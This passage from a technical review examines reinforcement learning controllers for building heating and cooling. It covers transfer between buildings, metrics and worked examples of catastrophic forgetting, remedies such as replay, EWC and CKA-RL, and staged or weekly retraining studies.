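| Rule with a narrower temperature range | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| The building's usual rule | 3.55 | 0.37 |
| SAC from scratch | 3.94 | 0.57 |

The fine-tuned policy used 21% less energy than the usual rule, 29% less than SAC trained from scratch, and 6% less than the most economical feedback controller. It also had the smallest violations.

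Only the fine-tuned policy ran in the real room. The table's results for all five controllers come from the room's digital twin, so they are less direct evidence than measurements would be. During the second half of the trial, the twin's temperature typically differed from the measured one by 0.92 °C, partly because people opened doors and windows. That error is larger than any of the differences in the last column. Some of it should cancel out because every controller ran in the same twin, but nobody knows how much.

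The comfort measure ignores how often violations occurred, because Coraci and colleagues divide each day's total violation by the number of violations to get an average size. A room that was 0.2 °C too cold all day would score better than one that was 0.4 °C too cold for an hour. The weather was also undemanding, with outdoor readings reaching 30 °C at times and the heating staying off for five days in a row.

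A longer simulation tested transfer in the opposite direction, from the second office to the first, with five seeds per learning method over three winter months. The fine-tuned policy used 34% less energy than one trained from scratch and 5% more than a specialist. The 5% difference is about the size of the spread between seeds. The fine-tuned policy's temperature violations were 40% larger than the specialist's, but this was 0.07 °C instead of 0.05 °C, a difference occupants would not notice.

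### Freezing layers in ten homes

All the Turin studies retrained the whole network. Huang and colleagues tested whether freezing the lower layers works better. They used models of ten North American homes, drawn from a set that other researchers had fitted to thermostat data. They first trained a SAC policy to run the heat pump in home A, with varying electricity prices and a comfort range that changed during the day. They then trained policies for the other nine homes in four ways, three of which used the policy from home A.

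| Method | Average episodes until the reward levelled off |
|---|---|
| Copy all weights and retrain all of them | 84 |
| Copy all weights and freeze the lower layers | 145 |
| Start afresh | about 227 |
| Start afresh, with the source policy's action as an extra input | 350 |

(The figure for starting afresh follows from Huang and colleagues' statement that full retraining was 2.7 times as fast.)

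Both methods that copied weights avoided the very low initial rewards of policies with random weights, which began as low as −100,000 per step. Full retraining began at around −10. Freezing layers slowed later training in homes whose walls and roof stored and lost heat at a very different rate from those of home A. Home G, the most different of the nine, needed 160 episodes with full retraining and 594 with frozen layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers had learned features specific to home A, which the upper layers could not correct.

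Freezing can still help in other settings. Coraci and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues on a larger cooling system, in which transfer worked best when the source and target policies shared two of the network's five layers. Freezing may also be more useful when there is very little data from the target building. The ten-home study did not test that case, since every method had hundreds of episodes available.

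The number of episodes also matters for fine-tuning on site. Huang and colleagues say training from scratch takes millions of steps, which suggests that an episode covers much of the 24-week heating season. If so, 84 episodes would take decades in a real home. The study shows which method learns fastest in a simulator, but a policy in a real home would have to be good enough within weeks, as in the Turin studies.

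### Source buildings that do not help

*Negative transfer* occurs when earlier training makes a policy learn more slowly or end up performing worse in the target building than if it had started from scratch. The last row of the ten-home table looks like an example of slower learning. Policies that received the source policy's suggested action took 350 episodes, compared with about 227 for those that received no help. An action that suits home A can be wrong in another home, so the new network has to learn when to ignore the suggestion.

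Genkin and McArthur (2023), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Minimize Reinforcement Learning Risks in Energy Optimization*, studied how much the choice of source building matters. They used records from three apartment towers, H, T and W, with the same type of chiller. Each tower served as a source for the other two, which gave six source-target pairs. The learned controller could raise, lower or keep the chilled-water temperature setpoint, and its reward depended on the chiller's efficiency. Neural networks trained on each tower's records simulated how the tower would respond.

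They transferred only the middle layers of the network, because the towers had different numbers of sensors and so needed different input layers. They then measured the *warm-up period* (the time until the controller's reward predictions settled) and how much the predictions varied during it. A factor of 1 in the table means transfer made no difference.

| Source | Target | Warm-up shorter by a factor of | Variance in warm-up lower by a factor of |
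|---|---|---|---|
| W | T | 6.20 | 131.63 |
| T | H | 4.59 | 4.41 |
| W | H | 4.45 | 8.03 |
| H | T | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| H | W | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| T | W | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Controllers trained in Tower W transferred well to the other two buildings, but controllers trained in those buildings did not shorten the warm-up in W. Genkin and McArthur report an average 25-fold reduction in variance, but this average comes almost entirely from one pair of buildings, and the median reduction is less than 4-fold.

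Without transfer, the warm-up in tower T lasted nearly three weeks, and the controller raised the chilled-water setpoint from 7.3 °C to above 20 °C, which in effect turned the cooling off. With transfer from W, the controller kept the setpoint close to its original value. Both versions eventually found the same optimum, so transfer made learning safer but didn't improve the final result.

Genkin and McArthur also write that transfer from T to H made the predictions much more variable during the warm-up and slightly more variable overall, but their table lists that pair as a clear improvement on every measure. The text and table also differ on the best pair, whose warm-up is 2.34 times shorter in the text and 6.20 times shorter in the table. The study is therefore weak evidence for negative transfer. It is stronger evidence that the benefit depends on the source, because the text and table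 both show that W was the best source and that transfer from T to W had almost no benefit.

An owner would want to know in advance which source to use. Genkin and McArthur scored the similarity of two towers by comparing statistics of their sensor readings, with a penalty if the source had more sensors than the target. More similar pairs benefited more, but there were only six pairs, from three towers. Huang and colleagues measured the difference in how quickly the source and target homes respond to heat, and found that it had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of episodes needed for full retraining. Home J differed a good deal from the source but still adapted in 66 episodes, perhaps because it responds quickly and the source responds slowly. Climate mattered most in the Turin offices.

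Both groups calculated these relations from the same buildings in which they had tested transfer. Neither tested its measure by using it to choose a source for a new building.

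## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it arises

Fine-tuning studies usually test a policy only in the new building. But a policy may face earlier training conditions again, such as when winter returns after six months of training on warm weather. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of performance on an earlier condition caused by training on a later one.

### A table of scores

Suppose a policy trains on N conditions one after another, and after each stage the researchers fix its weights and run it in all N. Write S(i, j) for its score on condition j after stage i. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build the usual measures from a table of this kind. The forgetting of condition j is

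F(j) = S(j, j) − S(N, j)

This is the score straight after training on j, minus the score at the end of the whole sequence. *Backward transfer* is the average change in score on the earlier conditions:

BWT = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ [S(N, j) − S(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to N − 1

It is negative if the policy has forgotten and positive if later stages improved its earlier skills. *Forward transfer* measures how much the earlier stages help on a condition the policy has not trained on yet. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as

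FWT = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ [S(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2 to N

where b(j) is the score of an untrained network on condition j.

The climate scores from Manjavacas and colleagues can illustrate forgetting. Suppose a policy trains in the cool climate, then the mixed one, then the hot one, and after each stage behaves exactly like a policy trained only in that climate, so it has kept nothing from earlier stages. Random setpoints stand in for the untrained network.

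| | Cool | Mixed | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, b(j) | −0.601 | −0.715 | −0.735 |
| After stage 1 (cool) | −0.226 | −0.361 | −0.482 |
| After stage 2 (mixed) | −0.251 | −0.344 | −0.460 |
| After stage 3 (hot) | −0.258 | −0.366 | −0.454 |

Forgetting is 0.032 for the cool climate and 0.022 for the mixed one, so backward transfer is −0.027. Forward transfer is the average of 0.354 and 0.275, or about 0.31. Like the generalisation gap, forgetting compares scores within a column.

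This hypothetical policy retains nothing from earlier training but loses little performance, because the policy for Arizona also works fairly well in Washington. Forgetting becomes catastrophic when training on the last condition produces actions that are bad in an earlier one. A policy actually trained on one climate after another could also perform worse than this hypothetical one, since a policy that starts from another climate's weights may never become as good as one trained from scratch. The forward transfer looks large mainly because it is measured against random setpoints, which perform poorly.

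Papers define these measures differently. Pan and colleagues set forgetting to zero when the score has improved, so a gain on one condition cannot cancel a loss on another. They also prefer a measure of forward transfer based on learning speed:

FT(j) = (A(j) − B(j)) / (1 − B(j))

A(j) is the average score over the whole of stage j, and B(j) is the average score of a fresh network trained on stage j for the same number of steps. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so building rewards would need rescaling first. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.6, forward transfer is 0.5. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.8, it is −1, so a slowdown produces a value of larger magnitude than an equal speed-up.

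All these measures can miss a temporary drop in performance. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) therefore also records the lowest score on each task while the policy trains on another. This figure would matter in an occupied building too, because the occupants would experience the drop even if the policy recovered by the end of the stage.

### One weight and two climates

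Forgetting can occur even in a controller with a single weight, w. Suppose its loss, which training tries to minimise, is (w − 1)² in the cool climate and (w − 3)² in the hot one. After training in the cool climate, w = 1.

Training in the hot climate uses gradient descent, which moves w a little way down the slope of the loss. The slope is 2(w − 3). With a step size of 0.1, each step changes w to w − 0.2(w − 3), which removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. After n steps,

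w = 3 − 2 · 0.8ⁿ

| Steps on the hot loss | w | Cool loss | Hot loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 1.81 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 3.19 | 0.05 |

The cool loss rises from 0 to about 3.2 because the update doesn't depend on it. The first step cuts the hot loss by 1.44 and raises the cool loss by only 0.16, but later steps cut the hot loss by less and raise the cool loss by more.

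Training on both climates together minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w = 2 and a loss of 1 in each climate. That is much better than the loss of 3.2 for the cool climate, but it's still a compromise, because separate weights of 1 for the cool climate and 3 for the hot one would give a loss of 0 in both.

Joint training therefore removes the damage caused by the order of training, but it cannot remove the loss from using one number for two climates. That loss is the hidden-context problem described in the earlier section on why policies fail.

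Context alone does not prevent forgetting either. Suppose the controller has an input c, which is 0 in the cool climate and 1 in the hot one, and its output is a + bc instead of w. The values a = 1 and b = 2 give the right output in both climates. But if the controller learns the cool climate first, it starts the second stage with a = 1 and b = 0. In the hot climate, a and b affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. After ten steps each has risen by 0.99. The output in the hot climate is then almost exactly right, but in the cool climate it is 1.99 instead of 1, which gives a loss of 0.99. Forgetting occurs even though c identifies the climate, because training in the hot climate changes a, which also determines the output in the cool one.

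*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) uses the word *interference* for tasks that need different responses to the same input. In one experiment, a network was shown images of two handwritten digits and learned to name the top-left digit, then the bottom-right one. When both tasks shared one set of outputs, the network forgot almost all of the first task, even with established remedies for forgetting. Giving each task its own outputs solved the problem.

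Researchers can test whether a network is unable to learn all the conditions together or forgets them because of the order of training by training it on all of them in mixed order. Nolle and colleagues did this with a simulated car that had to learn four kinds of parking: perpendicular, diagonal at 25°, diagonal at 50°, and parallel. When they drew a new task at random for every episode, the success rates were similar to those of policies trained on one task each. One network could therefore learn all four tasks, so the large losses when it learned them one after another came from the order of training.

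### Policy, value estimate and replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, changing the policy also changes the data. A controller moved to a hot climate soon stops heating, so its new experience contains almost no examples of heating a cold room. If it then returns to the cool climate, it starts exploring with a policy that rarely heats. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the data shifts in this way even within a single task.

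The estimate of future reward changes along with the policy. In SAC and TD3 the critic produces this estimate, and training in Arizona fits it to the value of each action there. Once training stops, only the policy chooses actions, so an overwritten critic does no immediate harm. But if training later resumes in Washington, the critic's estimates can push the policy away from actions that were still correct.

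Wołczyk and colleagues measured how much the critic matters for learning a new task. In 100 pairs of simulated robot tasks, they copied one part of the SAC controller at a time from the first task to the second. Copying the critic gave a forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the policy and 0.09 for using the old policy to explore. The experiment tested learning of the second task, not retention of the first, but it suggests that an overwritten critic takes a lot of training to rebuild.

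Off-policy methods are partly protected from forgetting while old experience stays in the replay buffer. In the parking experiment, where each task lasted 500,000 steps, PPO lost its skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the second task began. SAC, whose buffer held a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had dropped half of its perpendicular parking data, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer.

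Nolle and colleagues also tested Drama, a model-based method that trains a PPO policy inside a learned simulator. It forgot about as quickly as PPO, so the learned simulator gave no direct advantage.

For a building, how long this protection lasts depends on the length of each stage and the size of the buffer. With 20 simulated years per climate and a million-step buffer, data from the first climate would start to drop out about eight and a half years into the second stage and would all be gone eight and a half years into the third. A 10,000-step buffer would lose all of it in the first 104 days of the second stage.

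Old data can also interfere with learning. Poole and colleagues trained deep Q-learning policies on five versions of a simple grid game, taking each policy through the sequence four times. In the second round, the ordinary policy got worse at the first game while training on it. Poole and colleagues think this happened because the replay buffer was still full of steps from the fifth game.

### Other reasons for a low score

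A policy may do badly on an earlier condition because it has forgotten it, because it never learned it, or because of several other faults in staged training. Each of these causes can be checked with its own test.

| Fault | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Save a copy of the policy after stage j and compare it with the final policy on condition j | The saved copy does well and the final policy does badly |
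| Loss of plasticity | Train the old network and a fresh one on the same new condition | The old network learns less, and increasingly so the longer its earlier training, whatever that training covered |
| Negative transfer | Repeat that comparison after a different first condition, with equally long training | The old network's disadvantage depends on which condition came first |
| Overfitting to the last condition | Run the final policy in the last climate with a new year of weather | It does well only in the year it trained on |
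| Too little training | Train for longer on condition j before moving on | S(j, j) keeps rising |

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. One suspected cause is dormant units. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training shifts the weights so that this input is negative for every set of readings, the unit contributes nothing and gradient descent can no longer change it. A network with many dormant units is effectively smaller.

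Researchers have also linked the problem to hidden layers whose outputs become too alike, and to a loss surface that becomes too flat. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues review this work in *Reset & Distill* (2024) and conclude that each account explains only part of the problem. Plasticity can decline even when an agent trains on a single task, perhaps because the critic's targets shift as its own estimates change.

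Ahn and colleagues also found a case that loss of plasticity does not explain well. They trained SAC and PPO on three robot tasks in sequence, for three million steps each. Both algorithms could learn the second and third tasks from scratch, but after training on the first task, both failed completely on the second and then did much better on the third. A network that had lost its ability to learn should have failed on the third task too. Four published remedies for loss of plasticity did not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues attribute the failure to negative transfer from the first task, which can also occur between two buildings.

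They then measured negative transfer and forgetting separately on longer sequences. The next table shows SAC's results on the sequence they designed to be hard. Transfer is the success rate on each task immediately after learning it, minus the success rate of a network that learned it from scratch.

| Method | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.500 | 0.504 |
| Training the policy to repeat its old actions | −0.513 | 0.005 |
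| Reset and distil | −0.041 | 0.008 |

Repeating the old actions almost eliminated forgetting but did not reduce negative transfer. The third method, which Ahn and colleagues developed, resets one network to random weights before every task and trains it on that task alone. A second network then learns to imitate both the first network and stored examples from the earlier policies. This avoids negative transfer, but it also prevents the first network from benefiting from earlier tasks.

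A low forgetting score can be misleading for the same reason. On an easier sequence of tasks, plain fine-tuning with PPO had a forgetting score of 0.361, compared with 0.900 for SAC. Ahn and colleagues warn against concluding that PPO remembers better, since it learned fewer of the tasks and so had less to forget.

### Replaying data, protecting weights and adding modules

The most direct remedy is to keep some old data and continue training on it. In the one-weight example, this puts the cool loss back into the update and moves w towards 2. Developers can store the old observations, actions and rewards. Alternatively, they can use *behavioural cloning*, which means storing what the old policy did and penalising the new one for acting differently. Wołczyk and colleagues combined cloning with exploration by old policies and reached a final success rate of 87% on a benchmark of robot tasks,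 compared with 80% for the best earlier method.

Replay needs little storage for a building controller, although storage is often given as its main drawback. For the five-zone office, each stored step is 43 numbers, or about 6 megabytes a year at four bytes per number. The additional training time and the age of the data matter more. For example, records from before an owner replaced the windows no longer describe the building accurately. PPO is an on-policy method, so it cannot easily use old records. If the context is hidden, replay leads to a compromise, as it did with w = 2.

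Replaying values is harder than replaying actions. Poole and colleagues report that earlier researchers mostly protected only the policy, because also protecting the critic had made results worse. Deep Q-learning has no separate policy to protect, so Poole's team stored old value estimates and penalised the network for departing from them. With the basic method, some runs on the grid games succeeded and others failed entirely. The method became reliable when they added examples throughout training, refreshed the stored values for the current task, and applied the penalty from the start.

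The improved method scored an average of 0.91 across the five games and all four rounds, compared with 0.60 for ordinary deep Q-learning and 0.67 when its buffer was 30 times as large. A variant that reduces overestimated values scored 0.77 with no protection against forgetting, so inaccurate value estimates seem to have caused part of ordinary deep Q-learning's low score. The refreshing step requires information about which task is under way.

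A second approach is to protect the weights that mattered most for earlier conditions. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) estimates the importance of each weight and adds a penalty for moving it. With one weight, the loss in the hot stage becomes

(w − 3)² + k(w − 1)²

where k combines the weight's importance with the overall strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = (3 + k)/(1 + k). With k = 1, that is 2, the same compromise as in joint training. With k = 9, it is 1.2, which leaves a cool loss of only 0.04 but a hot loss of 3.24. Stronger protection prevents the controller from learning the hot climate.

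EWC needs little memory because it stores only the old weights and their importance. But it is difficult to tune, and it barely helped in the parking experiment. Without EWC, PPO's backward transfer was −0.904, so success on the earlier tasks fell by about 90 percentage points on average. The best EWC setting improved this only to −0.764. Forward transfer fell from 0.067 to 0.031 when Nolle and colleagues increased the penalty strength from 0.5 to 10.

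Separate modules avoid the conflict by giving each condition its own weights, as in the two-weight solution to the climate example. The modules can be whole networks, separate output layers on a shared network, or reserved portions of one network. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that methods which store each task's parameters have zero forgetting, provided someone tells the controller which task it faces. Later training cannot improve the stored modules either, because they stay fixed.

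That condition is easy to meet when the policy changes on fixed dates, as it does between heating and cooling in Buscemi and colleagues' work, but harder when a new tenant arrives or insulation deteriorates. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat an unidentified task as a form of partial observability, which adds to the difficulty of learning tasks in sequence. Kessler and colleagues let their controller try its different output layers and favour the one that earns the most reward, but in a building, every wrong choice would mean some hours of unsuitable temperatures.

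### CKA-RL

CKA-RL (continual knowledge adaptation for reinforcement learning) tries to get the benefits of modules without a complete network for each task. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, store the weights learned on the first task and represent every later task as a change to them. The weights for task k are

θ_k = θ_base + Σ α_j · v_j + v_k, summed over j = 1 to k − 1

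Here θ_base is the fixed list of weights from the first task. Each v_j is the stored change for an earlier task, and v_k, which starts at zero, is the change for the new task. The factors α_j sum to one and determine how much of each earlier change to reuse. Training on task k adjusts only v_k and the α factors, so it cannot overwrite the stored changes. When the store exceeds a set size, such as five, the method replaces the two most similar changes with their average. CKA-RL protects only the policy and starts each task with a new critic.

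Hu and colleagues tested it on 20 stages of robot tasks (ten tasks, each done twice), ten versions of the video game Space Invaders and eight of another game, Freeway. Each stage lasted a million steps, and they used ten random seeds. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance. The last column comes from a separate test, in which they ran only the final policy on all the tasks.

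| Method | Performance | Forward transfer | Final policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network for each task | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| One network, fine-tuned throughout | 0.21 | 0.39 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, with a copy saved after each task | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| PackNet (reserved weights for each task) | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
| CompoNet (a new module for each task) | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
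| CKA-RL | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

CKA-RL has the best figures in every column, but most of its improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from saving a copy of the network after each task. This is the only difference between the second and third rows, and it raises performance from 0.21 to 0.70. CKA-RL adds another 0.05. Because saving copies has such a large effect, the first column seems to measure each method with the weights it stored for the task being tested.

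The last column is closer to how one policy performs without a label identifying the task. CKA-RL scores 0.40, while a network trained only on the last task scores 0.28. The two kinds of score may not be fully comparable, because the final policy in the third row should be the same as the one in the second, yet it scores 0.37 in one test and 0.21 in the other. On Freeway, CKA-RL's forgetting score was 0.45, only slightly better than CompoNet's 0.49. PackNet's was 0.04, but its performance on Freeway was 0.28, compared with 0.79 for CKA-RL.

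CKA-RL's clearest advantage is its small size. By the tenth Space Invaders task, its parameters took up 11.5 megabytes, compared with 108 for CompoNet. Its advantage in learning speed came from the two video games, where the tasks are variations on one another. On the robot tasks, its forward transfer was −0.003, so earlier training did not speed up later learning.

Forgetting may also depend on the kind of network. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) argues that large robot models pretrained on general image and language data are naturally suited to learning one task after another through reinforcement learning. These models can do some tasks before any further training, so the paper also tests them on tasks left out of the sequence to check whether they keep that general ability. The small building networks described earlier start from random weights, so this result may not apply to them.

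## What happened when building controllers were trained in stages

Very few researchers have trained a building controller on one condition after another and then tested it again on the first. Manjavacas and colleagues did this with three climates, using the five-zone office and the same SAC settings as for their specialists. They tested whether a policy trained on several climates in turn could match or beat one trained on a single climate.

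### Cool, then mixed, then hot

The first policy was trained in the cool climate, then the mixed one, then the hot one, and afterwards was run in all three. The charts of the results don't give exact values, but the text ranks this policy against the three specialists, whose scores are known. The last column of the table is inferred from that ranking.

| Run in | Specialist for that climate | Policy trained only in hot | Policy trained in cool, mixed, hot |
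|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | −0.226 | −0.258 | below −0.258 |
| Mixed | −0.344 | −0.366 | below −0.366 |
| Hot | −0.454 | −0.454 | about −0.460 |

The policy did worse than the specialist in all three climates, by more than 14% in the cool climate, more than 6% in the mixed one and about 1% in the hot one. In the cool and mixed climates, it did worse than all three policies that had each trained in a single climate.

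Manjavacas and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting because the smallest loss was in the climate that came last in training. They checked by training a second policy in the reverse order, from hot to mixed to cool. It did much better than the first policy in the cool climate and worse in the other two, so they concluded that forgetting does occur.

The second policy also beat the cool specialist in the cool climate. Manjavacas and colleagues add that sequential training therefore "may not be worthwhile in these circumstances", but that inference fits poorly with the specialist's loss. They conclude that sequential training was unsuccessful "in most cases", which is consistent with one success.

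### What forgetting does not explain

The effect of training order is good evidence for forgetting. Both policies trained in the same three climates, so the difficulty of each climate cannot explain why the first policy did better in Arizona and the second did better in Washington.

Every run used the same random seed, which is a further reason to believe that the policy forgot some of what it had learned. If the first stage lasted as long as a specialist's training, the policy at the end of that stage should have been practically identical to the cool specialist, which scored about −0.226. After two more stages, the policy scored below −0.258 in the cool climate, which would be a drop of at least 0.032.

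But forgetting cannot explain the whole loss. A policy that had forgotten everything about the cool and mixed climates could still have matched the hot specialist. The first policy did worse than the specialist in all three climates, including the one it had just trained in.

Loss of plasticity, negative transfer from the earlier climates, or too short a last stage could each explain the first policy's shortfall. But all three should also have held back the second policy, which beat the specialist in the last climate it trained on. If each stage lasted 20 years, both policies trained for 60 years and the specialist for 20. The extra training might explain the second policy's success, but not the first policy's shortfall.

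Chance may explain both the first policy's shortfall in the hot climate and the second policy's lead over the cool specialist. Each training order was run only once. The shortfall was only about 0.006, and another seed could easily change a score by that much. The text does not give the size of the lead, but it may also be due to chance. The large loss in the cool climate is harder to attribute to chance.

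The result in the mixed climate is also puzzling. The second policy did worse there, even though that climate came second in both training orders, so neither policy had trained in it more recently.

### Twenty-eight years in the replay buffer

The replay buffer may also have affected the results. It could hold a million steps, or about 28 years of data, but the paper does not say how long each stage lasted or whether the buffer was kept between stages. The specialists trained for 20 years each, so the sequential policies may have trained for 20 years per climate or 20 years in total. The next table shows what the buffer would contain at the end of the last stage.

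| Assumption | First climate | Second climate | Last climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years per climate, buffer kept | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 20 years in total, buffer kept | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Buffer emptied before each stage | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, a policy should forget very little. The buffer would still hold every step from the first climate, and training would have used those steps most often because they had been there longest. The results fit the other two cases better.

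Researchers can easily start a new training stage with an empty replay buffer by mistake. Stable Baselines3, the software library that Manjavacas and colleagues used, does not save the buffer with the model, so a researcher who saves a policy after one stage and loads it for the next loses the old data unless they save the buffer separately.

The method for choosing the final policy may also have strengthened the effect of the training order. Each specialist policy was evaluated every four training years, and the best version was kept. If the last stage of sequential training used the same method and evaluated only on that stage's climate, it would have selected the version that performed best in the last climate, regardless of how much performance it had lost in the others.

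Manjavacas and colleagues suggest replay, regularisation (penalties on changing the weights) and other network designs as possible remedies. They also propose pooling data from several climates and drawing from a random climate at each time step. A simulator cannot do this directly, because a simulated office can't move from a New York winter to an Arizona summer in one 15-minute step. A developer could instead draw a new climate for each simulated year, or mix stored steps from all climates in each update.

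Training on a random climate each year, for the same total number of years, would be the most informative comparison. It would separate the effect of the training order from the difficulty of learning all three climates, as mixed training did in Nolle and colleagues' parking experiment. A convincing experiment on buildings would use several random seeds for each order and test the controller in every climate after every stage.

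Such an experiment would mainly help explain the mechanisms. A developer with weather files for three climates can use them all from the start, so he or she rarely has a reason to train in stages in a simulator. But a controller that learns in a real building has to learn in stages, because the seasons arrive one at a time.

### A campus building and weekly retraining

*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) studied that situation using data from a three-storey building at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, which contains offices, classrooms, a gymnasium and a small cafeteria. A central unit supplies air to the whole building, and smaller units heat or cool it further in each zone. Every half hour, the policy could raise or lower the temperature of the central air supply by up to 2 °F (about 1.1 °C).

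The policy never controlled the real building. Naug and colleagues trained neural networks on the building's records to predict its heating and cooling energy, and used these networks as a simulator. They then repeated the following steps every week:

1. Move a three-month window of records forward by one week.
2. Update the prediction networks on the records in the window. The early layers stay frozen and only the later, recurrent layers change.
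3. Continue training the existing policy with PPO in the updated simulator, for a million steps.
4. Test the policy on the following week.

A million half-hour steps is 57 years of operation, so the weekly retraining is possible only because it takes place in the learned simulator.

The test covered 31 weeks, from late April to the end of November 2019. The table compares the retrained policy with one whose weights stayed fixed. It gives each policy's average weekly energy savings relative to the building's old rule-based control, converted to kilowatt-hours.

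| | Retrained every week | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 55 | 56 |
| Heating | 33 | −47 |
| Total | 88 | 9 |

The two policies saved almost the same amount of cooling energy, so the whole difference came from heating, where the fixed policy used more than the old rules. (The table is better for comparing the policies than for judging the savings. The paper's charts show cooling on a scale of roughly 15 to 88 kWh per half hour, and the reported cut of about 12.6% would then save hundreds of kilowatt-hours a week.)

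An example from October shows how the difference arose. The fixed policy's training ended on 7 October, after a warm period in which it had learned to keep the supply air cool. When the weather turned cold on 12 October, it kept supplying cool air, which the units in the zones had to heat. Over the period shown, the fixed policy used 65% more heating energy than the old rules, while the retrained policy used 6.4% less.

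The retrained policy also did badly at first. It recovered after the update on 13 October, although the new records contained very little cold weather. With weekly updates, a change just after an update can cause almost a week of poor control.

In the October example, the fixed controller failed to generalise to a new season when the weather moved outside the range of its policy's recent training. Naug and colleagues describe the controller as losing performance over time, but nothing in the example suggests that the building had deteriorated. The policy had not forgotten anything either, because its weights did not change. The experiment is good evidence that retraining can repair the failure.

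The evidence on forgetting is much weaker. To preserve earlier knowledge, Naug and colleagues rely on the overlap between successive training windows, which share about 12 of their 13 weeks. This keeps each update small, but after three months the window contains none of its original data. By the end of November, the policy was training only on autumn records. The test ended before spring returned, so it never measured whether the policy still worked in weather it had not trained on for half a year. Running the November policy on the May records would have been a simple way to check.

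### Detecting a change before adapting

Weekly retraining can come too late after a sudden change and waste effort when nothing has changed. Naug and colleagues had proposed, as future work, retraining only when performance fell. They tested this on a simulated five-zone building with Nashville weather in *An End-to-End Relearning Framework for Building Energy Optimization* (Naug, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025).

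Their software fits a straight line to recent rewards and starts retraining if the line slopes downwards, explains more than 65% of the variation in reward (R² above 0.65), and has a p-value below 0.05. It runs this test over two periods at once, one of three to six hours for gradual changes such as weather, and one of two to three hours for quick changes such as a new setpoint.

The reward in this study includes total energy use, which rises steadily on a cold evening under any controller. Six hours of steadily falling rewards could therefore trigger retraining even if the policy is doing as well as possible. Slow deterioration may fail to trigger retraining when it is needed, because a filter that clogs over several months hardly changes the reward within six hours.

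A monitor could tell a change in the weather from a change in the building or its equipment by checking the predictions of a model of the building. If the model still predicts room temperatures correctly from the actual weather and heating, only the weather has changed. If its predictions are consistently too warm, the building may be losing more heat than before or the equipment may be delivering less.

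Once the software detects a change, it updates its prediction networks on the last 18 to 36 hours of data. Training on so little data could overwrite what the networks had learned, so Naug and colleagues use elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to protect it. Other networks forecast the weather for the next two or three days. The policy then trains in ten parallel simulations of that period before it resumes control of the building.

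EWC protects the prediction networks from forgetting but not the policy, which trains for the next few days and can forget other conditions. That may be acceptable if retraining is quick. The policy settled in 60% to 80% less time than PPO and DDPG policies that learned directly from the test building, although it used about ten times as many samples.

Over a simulated year, Naug and colleagues detected 75 changes in weather, setpoints, heat load or combinations of these. In the week after each change, their controller used less energy and kept temperatures closer to target than a standard set of rules, online PPO and online DDPG. It performed about as well as or better than MPC with learned models. They did not compare it with a policy with fixed weights or a version without EWC, so the results do not show how much EWC contributed.

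The system retrained at a fairly constant rate of 8 to 16 times a week, which suggests that it did forget. A controller that remembered earlier conditions should need less retraining when they returned. Naug and colleagues take the steady rate as a sign of "limited retention capacity". Even at eight times a week, the system would have retrained more than five times for each of the 75 changes, so false alarms may also have triggered some of the retraining.

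*Deep learning methods applied to modeling and policy optimization in large buildings*, a Vanderbilt thesis, describes the same approach and reports that it also ran in a real building on campus.

*Towards optimal HVAC control in non-stationary building environments combining active change detection* (Deng, Zhang and Qi, 2022) describes a method that looks for changes in the building environment and learns a control strategy for each environment it identifies. In single-zone and multi-zone simulations, the method improved energy savings by up to 13% and thermal comfort by up to 9% compared with ordinary deep Q-learning.

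A design like this can use detection both to decide when to retrain and to bring back the strategy for an earlier environment when that environment returns. Later training need not have overwritten that strategy. If the software misidentified the environment, though, the building would run under a strategy meant for other conditions. Deng and colleagues report that their method was stable against disturbances and also worked in an unseen building environment.

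### Regaining a task in five episodes

*Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* tested a controller that returned to its first task. The building was a simulated one with a heat pump, and the three stages differed in what the policy controlled:

- *Task 1*: only the power level of the heat pump, with default settings for its fan and for the pump that circulates the water.
- *Task 2*: all three.
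- *Task 3*: the same as task 1.

The controller had two parts. A SAC policy chose the actions, and a learned model predicted the next room temperature and reward. For every real step, the model supplied ten artificial ones for the policy to train on. A *hypernetwork*, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, generated the model's weights from a label for the current task. To limit forgetting, its training loss had two terms:

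loss = prediction error + 0.1 × change in generated weights

The second term penalises the hypernetwork if training on a new task alters the weights it would generate for earlier tasks.

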